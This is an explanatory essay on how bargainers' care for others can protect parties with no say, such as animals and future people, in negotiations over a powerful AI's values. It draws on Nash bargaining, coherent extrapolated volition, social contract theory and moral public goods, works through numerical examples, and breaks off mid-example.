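# How bargainers' care for others protects parties without bargaining power

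## Bargaining over an AI's values and the parties who cannot take part

Indirect protection is the protection a being gets from an agreement it took no part in, because someone who did take part cares what happens to it. Infants don't vote or sign contracts, but their parents do, and most parents do so with their children in mind. Pets depend on their owners in much the same way.

The idea matters for artificial intelligence because some writers expect people to negotiate one day over the goals of a very powerful AI system. The negotiators might be a few governments or companies or, on the most inclusive proposals, everyone alive. Animals, people not yet born and perhaps conscious computer programs would be affected by the result but have no say in it. Here, a bargainer is a person or group whose agreement the others need and whose preferences enter the bargain directly. A voiceless party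 is a being that the bargain affects but that takes no part in it.

### Why a shared AI needs a rule for compromise

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives two examples of a machine shared by owners who may disagree. In one, a couple gives conflicting orders to their domestic robot. In the other, two nations, friendly or hostile, consider deploying one extremely powerful AI together instead of each building its own. In both cases the machine will strike some compromise between its owners, even if nobody has specified how. Critch expects disagreement to persist rather than all the owners accepting a single compelling ethical principle. If they cannot agree on a policy for the shared machine, they can get separate ones. The couple would then have quarrelling robots, and the nations would enter an arms race that leaves each side less time to check that its system is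 safe.

That alternative limits what a rule for compromise can require of anyone. Critch observes that unless the parties find joint ownership attractive, there will be no joint system, so the question of whose values it should serve is moot. The rule therefore has to suit the people who can walk away. Hens and people born in 2150 can't, so the bargainers don't need to offer them terms.

One obvious rule is to add up the owners' utilities, giving each owner a weight. A person's utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the person prefers, so that between two gambles the person prefers the one with the higher average utility. The economist John Harsanyi defended weighted sums as the right way to combine people's preferences. Critch shows that a fixed weighted sum fails when the owners hold different beliefs about the world. In that case an efficient machine has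 to judge each owner's prospects by that owner's own beliefs, and over time it has to give more priority to owners whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. The weighted sum is adequate for owners with the same beliefs, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and the owners will bargain over them.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known answer in 1950. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) illustrates it with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff the country will charge on the Union's goods. If they fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join.

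To model a negotiation like this one, the analyst lists the possible agreements and works out how much each bargainer values them. Write u_i for the utility that bargainer i gets from an agreement. The analyst then asks what each bargainer gets if there is no deal. This is the disagreement point, d_i for bargainer i. An agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any single bargainer can bring about disagreement by refusing. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement that maximizes the product of the gains:

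(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n)

with nobody ending up below his or her disagreement point. If even one bargainer gains nothing the product is zero, and for a given total it is largest when the gains are equal.

Nash justified multiplying the bargainers' gains by listing four axioms, or properties that a bargaining rule ought to have. Pareto optimality requires that no other agreement would make one bargainer better off without making another worse off. Symmetry requires that bargainers in identical positions get identical gains. Scale invariance requires that the agreement not depend on the units or zero point used to express anyone's utility. Contraction independence requires that the agreement stay the same if options the bargainers would not have chosen are removed.

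Nash proved that his rule is the only one with all four properties, and for two bargainers the proof is short. Scale invariance lets us choose units so that both disagreement points are 0 and the Nash outcome gives each bargainer 1. Since bargainers can agree to toss a coin between agreements, the set of possible payoffs is convex, so no feasible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. In a larger, symmetric problem that contains every pair adding up to 2 or less, down to some low floor, symmetry and Pareto optimality force any rule with the four properties to pick 1 and 1. The original problem has only some of these options but still includes 1 and 1, so by contraction independence the rule must pick 1 and 1 there too.

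Economists have argued most about contraction independence. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, whose rival rule Kıbrıs also describes, thought a fair settlement should take into account the best result each bargainer could have hoped for, even if nobody gets it.

Scale invariance is the axiom that matters most for parties who cannot take part in the bargaining. Suppose, following Kıbrıs, that the tariff t runs from 0 to 1, that the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate country's is t, and that both get 0 without a deal. The product of the payoffs, (1 − t) × t, is largest at t = 1/2. If the Union's payoff is doubled to 2(1 − t), the product doubles at every tariff, so the best tariff is still 1/2. Adding a constant to a bargainer's utility also changes nothing, because the same constant is added to the disagreement point and cancels. Maximizing the sum of the payoffs would instead make the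 outcome depend on the units. The sum is 1 at every tariff with the original payoffs, but with the Union's payoff doubled it is 2 − t, which is largest at t = 0, so the Union gets everything only because its units changed.

A bargainer therefore cannot gain by insisting that she cares about something twice as much as the other side does, if she means only that her numbers are larger. The outcome depends on the rate at which she would trade one thing for another, including gambles. If the candidate country's payoff becomes the square root of t, for example, its attitude to risk changes: it is more anxious to avoid losing the deal, and the agreed tariff drops to 1/3, in the Union's favour. Likewise, care for an animal or a grandchild has weight in a Nash bargain to the extent that a bargainer would accept less of something else for their sake.

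The Nash solution also determines the weights that the weighted sum left open. The agreement that maximizes the product of the bargainers' gains also maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, in which each bargainer's weight is one divided by their gain. An extra unit of utility therefore counts for more when it goes to a bargainer who has gained less. Anyone who is not one of the bargainers has no such weight.

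### Two bargainers and a third person

The simplest case with a voiceless party has three people. Two of them bargain over how to divide 72 points among all three, and the third has no say. If the two bargainers fail to agree, nobody gets anything. In *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, Schwaninger (2021) analyses this problem for any total. When both bargainers care only about their own points, the solution gives each of them half and the third person nothing, which for 72 points is 36, 36, 0.

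An even split between the two bargainers gives a product of 36 × 36 = 1,296, and an uneven one such as 40 and 32 gives 1,280. If they give 12 points to the third person and keep 30 each, the product drops to 900, and at 24 points for everyone it is 576. Giving points to the third person lowers the product because the formula has no factor for her share. As Schwaninger notes, the third person's presence only adds irrelevant alternatives to an ordinary two-person division.

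Changing the bargainers' relative strength does not help her. If the first bargainer can get 12 points without a deal, the solution becomes 42, 30, 0. A weighted version of the rule, which Kıbrıs describes for bargainers of unequal power, gives 48, 24, 0 when one bargainer has twice the power of the other. Having something to lose does not help her either. Suppose she would have had 20 points if the talks had failed. The disagreement point in the product includes only the bargainers' payoffs, so the solution is still 36, 36, 0 and the agreement makes her 20 points worse off. The rule protects only the bargainers from losing by the deal.

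More generally, Nash's theory treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same set of possible payoffs and the same disagreement point, however much they differ physically. Kıbrıs reports that economists call this property welfarism and that some have criticized the theory for it. The usual complaint is that it discards information about rights, needs or history. The loss is more drastic for voiceless parties, because the theory does not distinguish an agreement under which a third person goes hungry from one under which she eats if the bargainers are indifferent between them.

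Whether this is a defect depends on what the rule is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes a descriptive reading, in which the Nash solution predicts how negotiations end, from a prescriptive one, in which it is advice an arbitrator might give. The result 36, 36, 0 is unsurprising as a prediction about two selfish people, but it would be monstrous as advice about what a powerful AI should do with the world, and hardly anyone offers it as that. Defenders of human-centred bargains rely on the fact that people are less selfish than the example supposes. If one bargainer's utility depends partly on how the third person fares, then her welfare affects that bargainer's factor in the Nash product.

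### Coherent extrapolated volition and the claim of indirect protection

The proposal that relies most explicitly on bargainers' care for others is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. CEV describes what an extremely capable AI should do once its makers can reliably give it a complicated goal. In the original statement, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposes that the AI carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and "were more the people we wished we were".

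"Extrapolated" means that the AI acts on what people would ask for if they were better informed, rather than what they actually ask for. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B, so granting his request would not help him. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only on matters where the improved wishes of many people agree. This agreement is not a simple majority vote, since a weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might give way to a strong, clear one among 10%. Yudkowsky also wants preventing something to require less agreement than bringing some specific thing about.

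A later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, specifies that the people whose wishes count are currently existing humans. It also explains why CEV might appeal to people with opposed values. They might agree on a procedure before anyone knows its output, much as two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to settle it by experiment.

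In both CEV and a Nash bargain, certain individuals contribute their preferences directly, and everybody else matters to the outcome only as far as those individuals want them to. CEV is not itself a Nash bargain, because it has no disagreement point or product of gains, and Yudkowsky left the method for combining wishes largely unspecified. Arbital also likens CEV to Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different moral theories can use their limited influence on the decisions that concern them most. Trading influence in this way is a form of bargaining.

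Some argue that parties who cannot take part in bargaining over an AI's values need no place of their own, because some of the people who do take part care about them. Arbital applies this argument to animals. It argues that an animal-rights activist does not need to seize control of the process, because most of humanity would not benefit much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI. A small part of the population that strongly objects should therefore be enough to prevent it. Others have held the same view with less argument. In the blog post *Moral Alignment*, a writer who has thought about AI alignment for years admits to having assumed that animals would "get brought along because humans care about them".

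The claim has support besides optimism about human kindness. Seats in the bargain go to those whose cooperation the project needs, so lacking one does not imply lesser moral worth, and a person who loves animals can use her seat on their behalf. Yudkowsky has further reasons, concerning fairness among the humans who would have to accept the plan, for leaving animals out of the group whose wishes the AI would extrapolate. Some critics would instead extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings.

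But the claim depends on conditions that may fail, and Yudkowsky described such a failure in 2004. Suppose that only 20% of people care about kindness, even after extrapolation, and the other 80% are merely sensible enough not to vote for anything that would hurt themselves. The 80% might still approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it however they like, even to create innocent conscious beings and torture them, because the rule would not hurt the 80%. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it. He declined to block this outcome in advance because he thought that programmers who fix the outcome to suit their own conscience have in effect taken over the world.

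The 20% is assumed, not estimated, and the story is in tension with his remark that a determined tenth of humanity can outweigh a lukewarm majority. Which of the two applies depends on how strongly the majority wants to do as it likes with its computers, and on whether the procedure weighs the strength of people's wishes or only counts people. The Arbital argument assumes the favourable answer on both points.

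### Earlier versions in social contract theory

Philosophers faced the same problem long before anyone proposed bargaining over an AI's values. Social contract theories explain justice or morality as the terms that suitable parties would agree to, so they have to account for those who cannot be parties.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls had to explain how a contract could protect future generations, who cannot take part in it. His contracting parties choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, and they take no interest in one another's interests. They know, however, that they are all alive at the same time. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that, so purely self-interested parties would have no reason to save for those who come later. Rawls therefore added the assumption that the parties resemble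 heads of families and care about at least their nearest descendants. Future people get a just share of savings because the contracting parties care about them.

Rawls later gave up the assumption that the parties care about their descendants. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), they instead choose a savings principle that they would want every earlier generation to have followed, which does not depend on family affection. Actual negotiations cannot rely on the original assumption, because Rawls could stipulate that every party cares, while real bargainers care to varying degrees and some do not care at all. Rawls also did not extend the assumption to animals, which he placed outside the theory of justice while holding that cruelty to them is wrong.

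Jan Narveson's "Animal Rights" (1977) considers a view of morality as an agreement among rational, self-interested people, each of whom accepts limits on their own conduct in return for limits on everyone else's. Animals get no rights from this agreement because they can neither make it nor keep it. Infants can't either, but Narveson answered that the adults making the agreement have a strong interest in children, especially their own, and will want the rules to protect them.

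Tom Regan, the best-known philosophical defender of animal rights, took up this answer in his book *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) and in a short essay of the same name (1985). He agreed that a contract among self-interested people would protect children through what he called the sentimental interests of others, and that it would protect pets, whales, baby seals and any other animals that enough people are fond of in the same way. But he objected that, on the contract view, we owe our duties involving a child to the parents, so a person who injures the child wrongs only the adults who mind. He also objected that these duties weaken where people care less. Few people are attached to farm animals or laboratory rats, so their pain, however real, would not count as a wrong. Regan thought the problem extended to human beings too, since a contract among some people could license caste or racial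 discrimination against the rest.

Regan's objection and the Arbital argument both apply to farm animals, and they differ less in theory than in what they assume people will have at stake. Regan had in mind a society in which few people care about hens and a great many want cheap eggs. The activists in the Arbital argument live in a world so rich that the majority gives up almost nothing by leaving the hens alone.

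## How a bargainer's care turns into a share for a voiceless party

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) illustrated his rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter. Each owns a few things, and a table lists what every item is worth to each of them. Bill's ball, for instance, is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and Jack's toy is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack. In the Nash solution, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife.

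A person's reasons for valuing something make no difference to the result. Suppose Jack has a daughter who plays with the toy, and that for her sake it is worth 5 to him instead of 1. In the new Nash solution Jack keeps the toy, Bill keeps the ball, and the rest of the trade stays the same. The daughter took no part in the trade, and her attachment to the toy affects the result only through how much her father values it. If he had never noticed that she liked it, it would have gone to Bill.

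### The share equals the bargainers' average care

To measure how much protection care provides, replace the toys with one unit of resources that the bargainers can divide in any way they like. There are n bargainers. Bargainer i keeps x_i, the voiceless party gets w, and x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n + w = 1. If the talks fail, everyone gets nothing, including the voiceless party. Bargainer i's utility is

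u_i = x_i^(1−a_i) × w^(a_i)

where a_i is the care parameter, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. At a_i = 0 the second factor drops out and the bargainer cares only about x_i. Economists call this form of utility Cobb-Douglas, and it makes the care parameter easy to interpret: a bargainer who could divide the whole unit alone would give the voiceless party exactly the fraction a_i. Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, uses the same function for a husband or wife who cares about the other, and reads the parameter in the same way.

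Since every disagreement payoff is zero, the Nash product is simply u_1 × u_2 × … × u_n. Collecting the powers of w turns it into

x_1^(1−a_1) × … × x_n^(1−a_n) × w^(a_1 + … + a_n)

When two selfish bargainers divided 72 points, the product had no factor for the third person. If the bargainers care about that person, the product includes a factor for them, with an exponent equal to the sum of everyone's care for them.

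Suppose that one of the uses of the resources has the exponent p and currently gets the amount s. Adding a little to it raises the logarithm of the product at the rate p/s. If this rate were higher for one use than for another, the bargainers could raise the product by moving resources to the use with the higher rate. At the best division, therefore, p/s is the same everywhere, and each use gets a share in proportion to its exponent. The exponents add up to n, because each bargainer contributes 1 − a_i and a_i, which together make 1. So each share is the exponent divided by n:

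w = (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n) / n

x_i = (1 − a_i) / n

The voiceless party's share is the average of the bargainers' care parameters. Ten bargainers will agree to give it 5% if each would give 5% when deciding alone, or if one would give half and the others nothing.

Two of Nash's assumptions are more demanding here than in an ordinary trade. The first is that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, which here include how much the other cares about a third party. The second is that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. If one bargainer cares about a third party, the other could affect that bargainer's well-being by helping or harming the third party on his own. The model excludes this by giving everyone zero when the talks fail.

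### An equal split followed by a gift

Suppose bargainers A and B have care parameters 0.2 and 0. The formulas give the voiceless party a share of w = 0.1, with x_A = 0.4 and x_B = 0.5. At this division the Nash product is about 0.152. It drops to 0.145 if A takes back half of the voiceless party's share, and to 0.139 if B instead gives the voiceless party another 0.1. If the voiceless party gets nothing, A's utility is zero and so is the product.

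The result is the same as if A and B first split the unit equally and A then gave the voiceless party a fifth of her half, as she would if nobody else had a say. Suppose A's side of the agreement, meaning her own share plus the voiceless party's, comes to s. She does best to keep 80% of it and give the voiceless party 20%, and her utility is then about 0.61 × s. B gets 1 − s, so the product of their utilities is 0.61 × s × (1 − s). This is largest at s = 1/2, whatever the constant. A's care therefore affects how she divides her side of the agreement but not how big that side is.

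So the voiceless party has weight in the bargain only through A's care. If A stops caring, the voiceless party gets nothing and A keeps the whole 0.5. B's position is the same either way.

When several bargainers care about the voiceless party, the result corresponds to what economists call a Lindahl equilibrium, after Erik Lindahl. In this arrangement people pay for shared goods at personal prices, set so that everyone wants the same amount. Tao and Zheng (2025) prove in *Fisher Meets Lindahl* that, for a broad class of utility functions and fixed budgets, the Lindahl equilibrium is the division that maximizes the product of people's utilities, each raised to the power of that person's budget. With equal budgets, this is the ordinary Nash product with disagreement payoffs of zero. The proof requires each person's utility to double when all amounts double, along with a few more technical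 conditions. The care model meets these conditions, with the voiceless party's share as the shared good.

Suppose A's care parameter is 0.3, B's is 0.1, and each has a budget of one half. People with Cobb-Douglas utility spend fixed fractions of their budgets on each good, so A spends 0.15 on the voiceless party and B spends 0.05, for a total of w = 0.2. A contributes three quarters of each unit and B contributes one quarter, and at those rates both want the voiceless party to have exactly 0.2. Without this agreement, if they gave separately after an equal split, each would give less because the other was already giving.

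The voiceless party's share also depends on who is bargaining. If a third bargainer who does not care about the voiceless party joins A and B in the first example, w falls from 0.1 to 0.067, even though A and B care as much as before. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's story about a world in which only 20% of people care about kindness. If each of those people would give the voiceless party a quarter of everything and the rest would give nothing, the voiceless party gets 5%. This 5% is a share of resources, and it doesn't stop the other 80% from using their own shares cruelly.

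In this model, w does not depend on how much good the resources do. Suppose each unit helps the voiceless party ten times as much as before, and A's utility depends on the help rather than the number of units. Then 10w replaces w in her utility function, which multiplies her utility by 10^0.2 at every division. The Nash solution is scale invariant, so the division does not change. Similarly, if the voiceless party is a population whose average welfare A cares about, and it grows tenfold, its members still share the same 0.1 unless A's care parameter rises with their numbers.

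A's own idea of what is good for the voiceless party also matters. *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) distinguishes caring from paternalism. A caring person is indifferent between two options whenever the loved one is, whereas a paternalistic person may have her own preferences about what the loved one consumes. The two are equivalent when there is only one kind of resource, but they may lead to different choices when A is deciding how hens should live, and the hens cannot tell her if she has misjudged what is good for them.

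### Attitudes to risk

The equal split depends on each bargainer's attitude to risk as well as on what each prefers. Tao and Zheng show this with two people who each have half of a budget of 1 to spend on two shared projects. If x_1 and x_2 are the amounts spent on the projects, the first person's utility is 2x_1 + x_2 and the second's is the logarithm of x_1 + 2x_2. The Lindahl equilibrium funds both projects equally, but the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of utilities, gives them about 0.15 and 0.85. Without the logarithm, equal funding would maximize the product too. Taking the logarithm does not change which of two certain outcomes the second person prefers, but it changes her attitude to gambles and the outcome at which her utility is zero, and the Nash solution depends on both.

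A carer's attitude to risk therefore affects the voiceless party. In the example with care parameters 0.2 and 0, replacing A's utility by its square root makes her more cautious, as the same change did when it lowered the candidate country's tariff. She would still give away a fifth if she decided alone, but the exponents in the Nash product are now 0.4 for her own share, 0.1 for the voiceless party and 1 for B. B therefore gets 0.667, A keeps 0.267 and the voiceless party gets 0.067. If B is the cautious one instead, the voiceless party gets 0.133. A voiceless party is better off with a carer who bargains well. Caution can also help a bargainer if an agreement might turn out worse for her than no deal, because the others must then offer her better terms to get her consent. An agreement over a new and powerful technology could well carry that risk.

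The Nash solution is still linked to equal budgets under more general preferences. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020) covers any choice among finitely many social alternatives. It defines a set of outcomes, the equitable solution, that always includes the Nash solution. The payoffs in this set are exactly those of the Lindahl equilibria in a corresponding economy of shared goods where every bargainer has the same income. The voiceless party has no income because it isn't a bargainer, so others have to spend theirs on it.

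### Additive care

Under the Cobb-Douglas form, a bargainer who cares at all about the voiceless party has a utility of zero when that party gets nothing (w = 0), however much she keeps for herself. She would give up almost anything to avoid that outcome, so w is always positive if anyone cares even slightly. Few people care about strangers or farm animals in that way.

A simpler assumption is that A values each unit for the voiceless party at a constant α times a unit for herself, so that u_A = x_A + αw, while u_B = x_B. As before, let s be the total for A's side of the agreement. If α is below 1, A values a unit more when she keeps it, so she keeps all of s and her utility is s. If α is above 1, she gives all of s to the voiceless party and her utility is αs. The product of the two utilities is then s × (1 − s) or αs × (1 − s), and both are largest at s = 1/2. B therefore gets half in either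 case, while the voiceless party gets nothing when α is below 1 and the other half when α is above 1. If α is exactly 1, A is indifferent to how her half is divided.

A bargainer with α = 0.99 cares about the voiceless party almost as much as about herself, but her care has no effect in this bargain. The Cobb-Douglas bargainer with a care parameter of 0.2 secures a tenth of the total for the voiceless party, though it would be hard to argue that she cares more than the first bargainer.

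The two forms belong to one family of utility functions, which Tao and Zheng also use:

u_A = ((1 − a) × x_A^ρ + a × w^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ, at most 1, determines how well resources for one party make up for a lack of resources for the other. At ρ = 1, a gain for A makes up for the voiceless party's loss at a constant rate, which is additive care. As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and as ρ falls without limit, A comes to care only about whichever of the two has less. I keep a at 0.2 throughout, so at every value of ρ, if A and the voiceless party had equal amounts, A would give up a quarter of a unit of her own for each unit the voiceless party gained. By that measure, her care is equally strong in all these cases. All of these functions meet Tao and Zheng's condition on doubling, so B always gets 0.5, and A and the voiceless party split the rest of the unit as follows.

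| A's care, with a = 0.2 | A keeps | Voiceless party gets |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (ρ = 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ near 0) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ρ = −1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Only the smaller share matters (ρ without limit) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Even if we know how strongly bargainers care about the voiceless party at equal shares, that party could get anything from nothing to a quarter of the total. Schwaninger came to a similar conclusion after applying the Nash solution to three standard models of people who dislike inequality. Such models give much the same predictions for a wide range of decisions that one person makes alone, but their predictions for a bargain with a powerless third person were "highly sensitive to the assumed utility function".

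The all-or-nothing result, which can leave the voiceless party with nothing, comes from assuming that the thousandth unit is worth as much to A as the first, not from additive care itself. Browning and colleagues describe a common model in which a parent's utility is her own satisfaction plus her child's multiplied by a weight. If satisfaction is the logarithm of resources and the weight is 1/4, a parent deciding alone gives the child a fifth of the resources, exactly as a Cobb-Douglas parent with a = 0.2 would. She prefers to spread the resources because each further unit matters less to whoever gets it.

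Regan's argument and the Arbital argument about animals differ over how much people would have at stake, and an example makes the difference more exact. Suppose A's satisfaction from her own resources is the logarithm of 1 + x_A, and she gains another 0.1 for every unit that goes to the voiceless party. An extra unit for herself is worth about 1/(1 + x_A), which falls below 0.1 once she has more than 9 units. With 5 units to spend, she gives nothing away. With 50, she keeps 9 and gives away 41. Her care is equally weak in both cases. The optimistic view of bargaining in a very rich world is correct for people like her.

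A government that wants as much territory as it can get, or a person who wants as many descendants as possible, may value the last unit as much as the first. If such a bargainer also has additive care with α below 1, the voiceless party gets nothing, however large the pie. Bargainers who each care too little to give alone may still gain by agreeing to give together, but that cannot happen here because only A cares.

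### When the loved one is also a bargainer

Most economic research on bargaining between people who care about each other is about marriage. Pollak notes that even formal theories of bargaining in marriage usually assume that both spouses are selfish, and he asks what changes when they are not.

Suppose a couple is dividing 100 units. If both are selfish, they could agree on any division that uses up all 100, depending on their fallback positions. Now suppose each cares about the other. Deciding alone, the wife would give her husband 20, and the husband would give her 30. They would not agree on 90 for her and 10 for him, because both would prefer 80 and 20. For the same reason, they would not agree on any division that gives her less than 30. The possible bargains are therefore those that give her between 30 and 80. All of these were also possible when the couple was selfish, so altruism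 rules out some bargains without adding any.

Pollak's argument assumes only that bargainers don't leave mutual gains unused, so it applies to every cooperative bargaining rule, including the Nash solution, and to any fallback positions. It also covers what he calls excessive altruism, in which each spouse wants the other to have the larger share of what they disagree about. If the wife would keep only 40 for herself and the husband would give her 70, the possible bargains give her between 40 and 70, with her arguing for less and him for more. Browning and colleagues had already observed that love rules out the most unequal outcomes and leaves a couple less to disagree about, and Pollak works out when and why this happens.

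Pollak thinks this explains why spouses with little power often do better than selfish bargaining would predict. In nineteenth-century England, a married woman could not own property until the law changed in 1870, custody law strongly favoured fathers, and divorce was almost impossible. A selfish husband could have kept nearly everything, but one who cared about his wife would not have wanted her share to fall below the amount he would choose for her. Pollak presents this as a motivating example and does not test the explanation against others, such as custom or concern about what the neighbours would think.

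The same reasoning applies to a loved one who is not a bargainer. Bargainers who use all mutual gains will not agree to a division in which a carer would want to give her loved one some of her own share. With a selfish B and a Cobb-Douglas A whose care parameter is 0.2, every efficient agreement gives the voiceless party a fifth of whatever B does not get. This holds for any cooperative rule, and here the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also gives B 0.5 and the voiceless party 0.1.

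A's care for a voiceless party makes new bargains possible, whereas Pollak concluded that altruism between spouses adds none. Two selfish bargainers never give anything to a third person, so the possible bargains are the divisions in which the third person's share, w, is 0. Once A cares, they are the divisions in which w is a fifth of what B leaves. Only the division in which B takes everything is possible in both cases. In Pollak's marriage, both spouses can hold out for a share, so every division is possible without altruism, and altruism can only rule some out. A voiceless party cannot hold out, so divisions that give it a share become possible only when a bargainer cares about it.

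The amount a carer would give when deciding alone is the least a husband with bargaining power can get, but the most a voiceless party can get. If the wife would give her husband 20, he gets at least 20 when they bargain. If A would give a voiceless party 0.2, it gets that much only if B receives nothing, and its share w falls toward zero as B gets more. With several Cobb-Douglas bargainers, w always lies between the smallest care parameter and the largest.

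If A cares about B instead of a third party, with a parameter of 0.2, and B is selfish, the Nash solution maximizes x_A^0.8 × x_B^1.2. B then gets 0.6, which is his own half plus a fifth of A's half. The voiceless party that A cared about just as much got only 0.1, because it received a fifth of A's half but had no half of its own.

Children live in the household but have little say in its bargains. Pollak treats parents' spending on them as a good that both parents share, and shows that for any given amount of it, altruism between the spouses still narrows the possible divisions of what remains. That spending is what protects the children, and its amount depends on how much the parents want the shared good compared with things for themselves. Browning and colleagues call it a strong assumption that children matter to a household's choices only through their parents' utility. The alternative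 is to treat a child as another decision maker, which would give the child its own factor in a Nash product, as a trustee would. They consider it very difficult to say when that is right, and suggest that it may depend on the child's age, education, occupation and income.

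## When many bargainers each care a little

A bargainer with additive care who valued a unit for the voiceless party at 0.99 of a unit for herself gave that party nothing, because the other bargainer did not care about it. If both bargainers cared this much, each would be willing to give up a unit provided the other did the same, because the voiceless party would then gain two units for the one she lost.

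Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, as clean air does. Everyone would like to have it but would prefer that somebody else paid, which is known as free-riding. A voiceless party's welfare is a public good for the people who care about it. If hens live better, everyone who cares about hens gets what they wanted, including those who gave nothing. A moral public good is an outcome that many people value a little for others' sake but that none of them finds worth paying for alone.

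### Nobles and peasants

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles receive about 90% of all income. Each person's welfare is the logarithm of their income. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined, so he gives each peasant's welfare a millionth of the weight of his own.

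Suppose a country has 1,000 nobles. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant than about himself. He therefore values a coin 100 times more in his own hands than in a peasant's, and he keeps it. If a tax takes one coin from every noble, however, the peasants receive 1,000 coins, and he values that ten times as much as the coin he pays. Every noble therefore wants the tax, even though none of them would donate on his own.

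Suppose a tax takes a fraction t of the nobles' income and divides the money equally among the peasants. If each peasant starts with 1 coin, a noble ends up with 10,000 × (1 − t) and each peasant with 1 + 10t. A noble's utility is the sum of the logarithms of these two amounts, so he wants their product to be as large as possible. The product is 10,000 with no tax, peaks at 30,250 with a 45% tax, and falls back to 10,000 at 90%. The nobles therefore most want a 45% tax, which gives the two classes equal total incomes. The 90% tax that Christiano says they prefer is roughly the highest they would accept in place of none. Issa Rice works out this limit for any number of nobles and peasants in *Moral public goods example*. If the nobles had started with half of all income or less, they would have wanted no tax.

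### Separate gifts and a joint agreement

The Cobb-Douglas model gives a similar result without any difference in wealth. Suppose 100 bargainers each have a care parameter of 0.2 and an equal claim on one unit of resources. Under the Nash solution, the voiceless party gets the bargainers' average care, 0.2. If instead each bargainer takes her 0.01 and decides separately what to give, she wants to keep four times what the voiceless party has, because 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4. She doesn't care who provided the voiceless party's resources, so she stops giving once w, the total of everyone's gifts, reaches a quarter of what she keeps.

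So the voiceless party gets a quarter of what one person keeps, however many people care about it. In general, each of n carers keeps (1 − a)w/a, and these amounts together with w must add up to 1, which gives

w = a / (n(1 − a) + a)

For n = 100 and a = 0.2, separate giving provides about 0.0025 of total resources, an eightieth of what the bargain provides. Each carer gives a quarter of one percent of her share when giving separately and a fifth of it under the bargain. Yet by her own utility function, the bargain is about as good for her as separate giving would be if everyone's resources doubled.

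The earlier model gave everyone zero if the talks failed, whereas here the natural fallback is for each bargainer to give separately. This makes no difference when the bargainers are identical. They have the same fallback and preferences, so they gain equally and still choose 0.2.

How much a bargain adds depends on how many of the bargainers care. In the next table, the 100 bargainers still have equal claims, and the fallback is zero again. Those who care have a parameter of 0.2, and everyone else has 0.

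| Carers among 100 bargainers | Voiceless party's share from separate gifts | Share from the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.20 |

When only one bargainer cares about a party without bargaining power, she has nobody to pool with, so that party gets what she would have given anyway. A hundred such bargainers giving separately provide only a quarter more in total than one does.

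The calculation probably underestimates how much people would give separately. *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Kolstad 2011) describes the economist James Andreoni's result that, in models of this sort, the average gift shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Yet about half of American households claimed charitable donations on their tax returns. Andreoni's explanation was that people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called warm glow. Someone who gives for that reason has no reason to give less when others give. If each of the 100 carers gave a fifth of her share whatever the others did, separate gifts would add up to 0.2 and the bargain would add nothing. Pooling helps to the extent that people care about what the voiceless party ends up with, rather than about their own part in providing it.

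### The 1/n threshold

With additive care, where u_i = x_i + αw, pooling has an all-or-nothing effect. If n equal carers each give up one unit, each loses 1 and gains nα, so they agree to give whenever α > 1/n, whereas a carer deciding alone gives only if α > 1.

When α = 0.6, a carer who bargains with a selfish person keeps her half, as before, and the voiceless party gets nothing. If a second carer with the same α replaces the selfish person, the Nash solution gives the voiceless party the whole unit, because each unit the two carers give it raises their combined utility by 0.2. If they keep half each, each has a utility of 0.5 and the Nash product is 0.25. If they give everything away, each has 0.6 and the product is 0.36. In the Cobb-Douglas model, by contrast, a second equal carer only doubles the voiceless party's share.

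The number of bargainers can therefore matter more than how much each one cares. If three heads of government each valued the resources of the party without bargaining power at α = 0.2, they would agree to give it nothing, while six would agree to give it everything.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought by William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, applies this reasoning to a very rich world after the arrival of advanced AI. It credits Milton Friedman with first noticing the underlying idea. In its main example, 10 billion people have $10,000 each. They can spend it on ordinary comforts, which soon lose their appeal, on a private project that only the buyer values, such as simulations of himself, or on a shared project that everybody values slightly, such as new civilizations full of happy people. Each person values a dollar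 spent on his private project five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared one.

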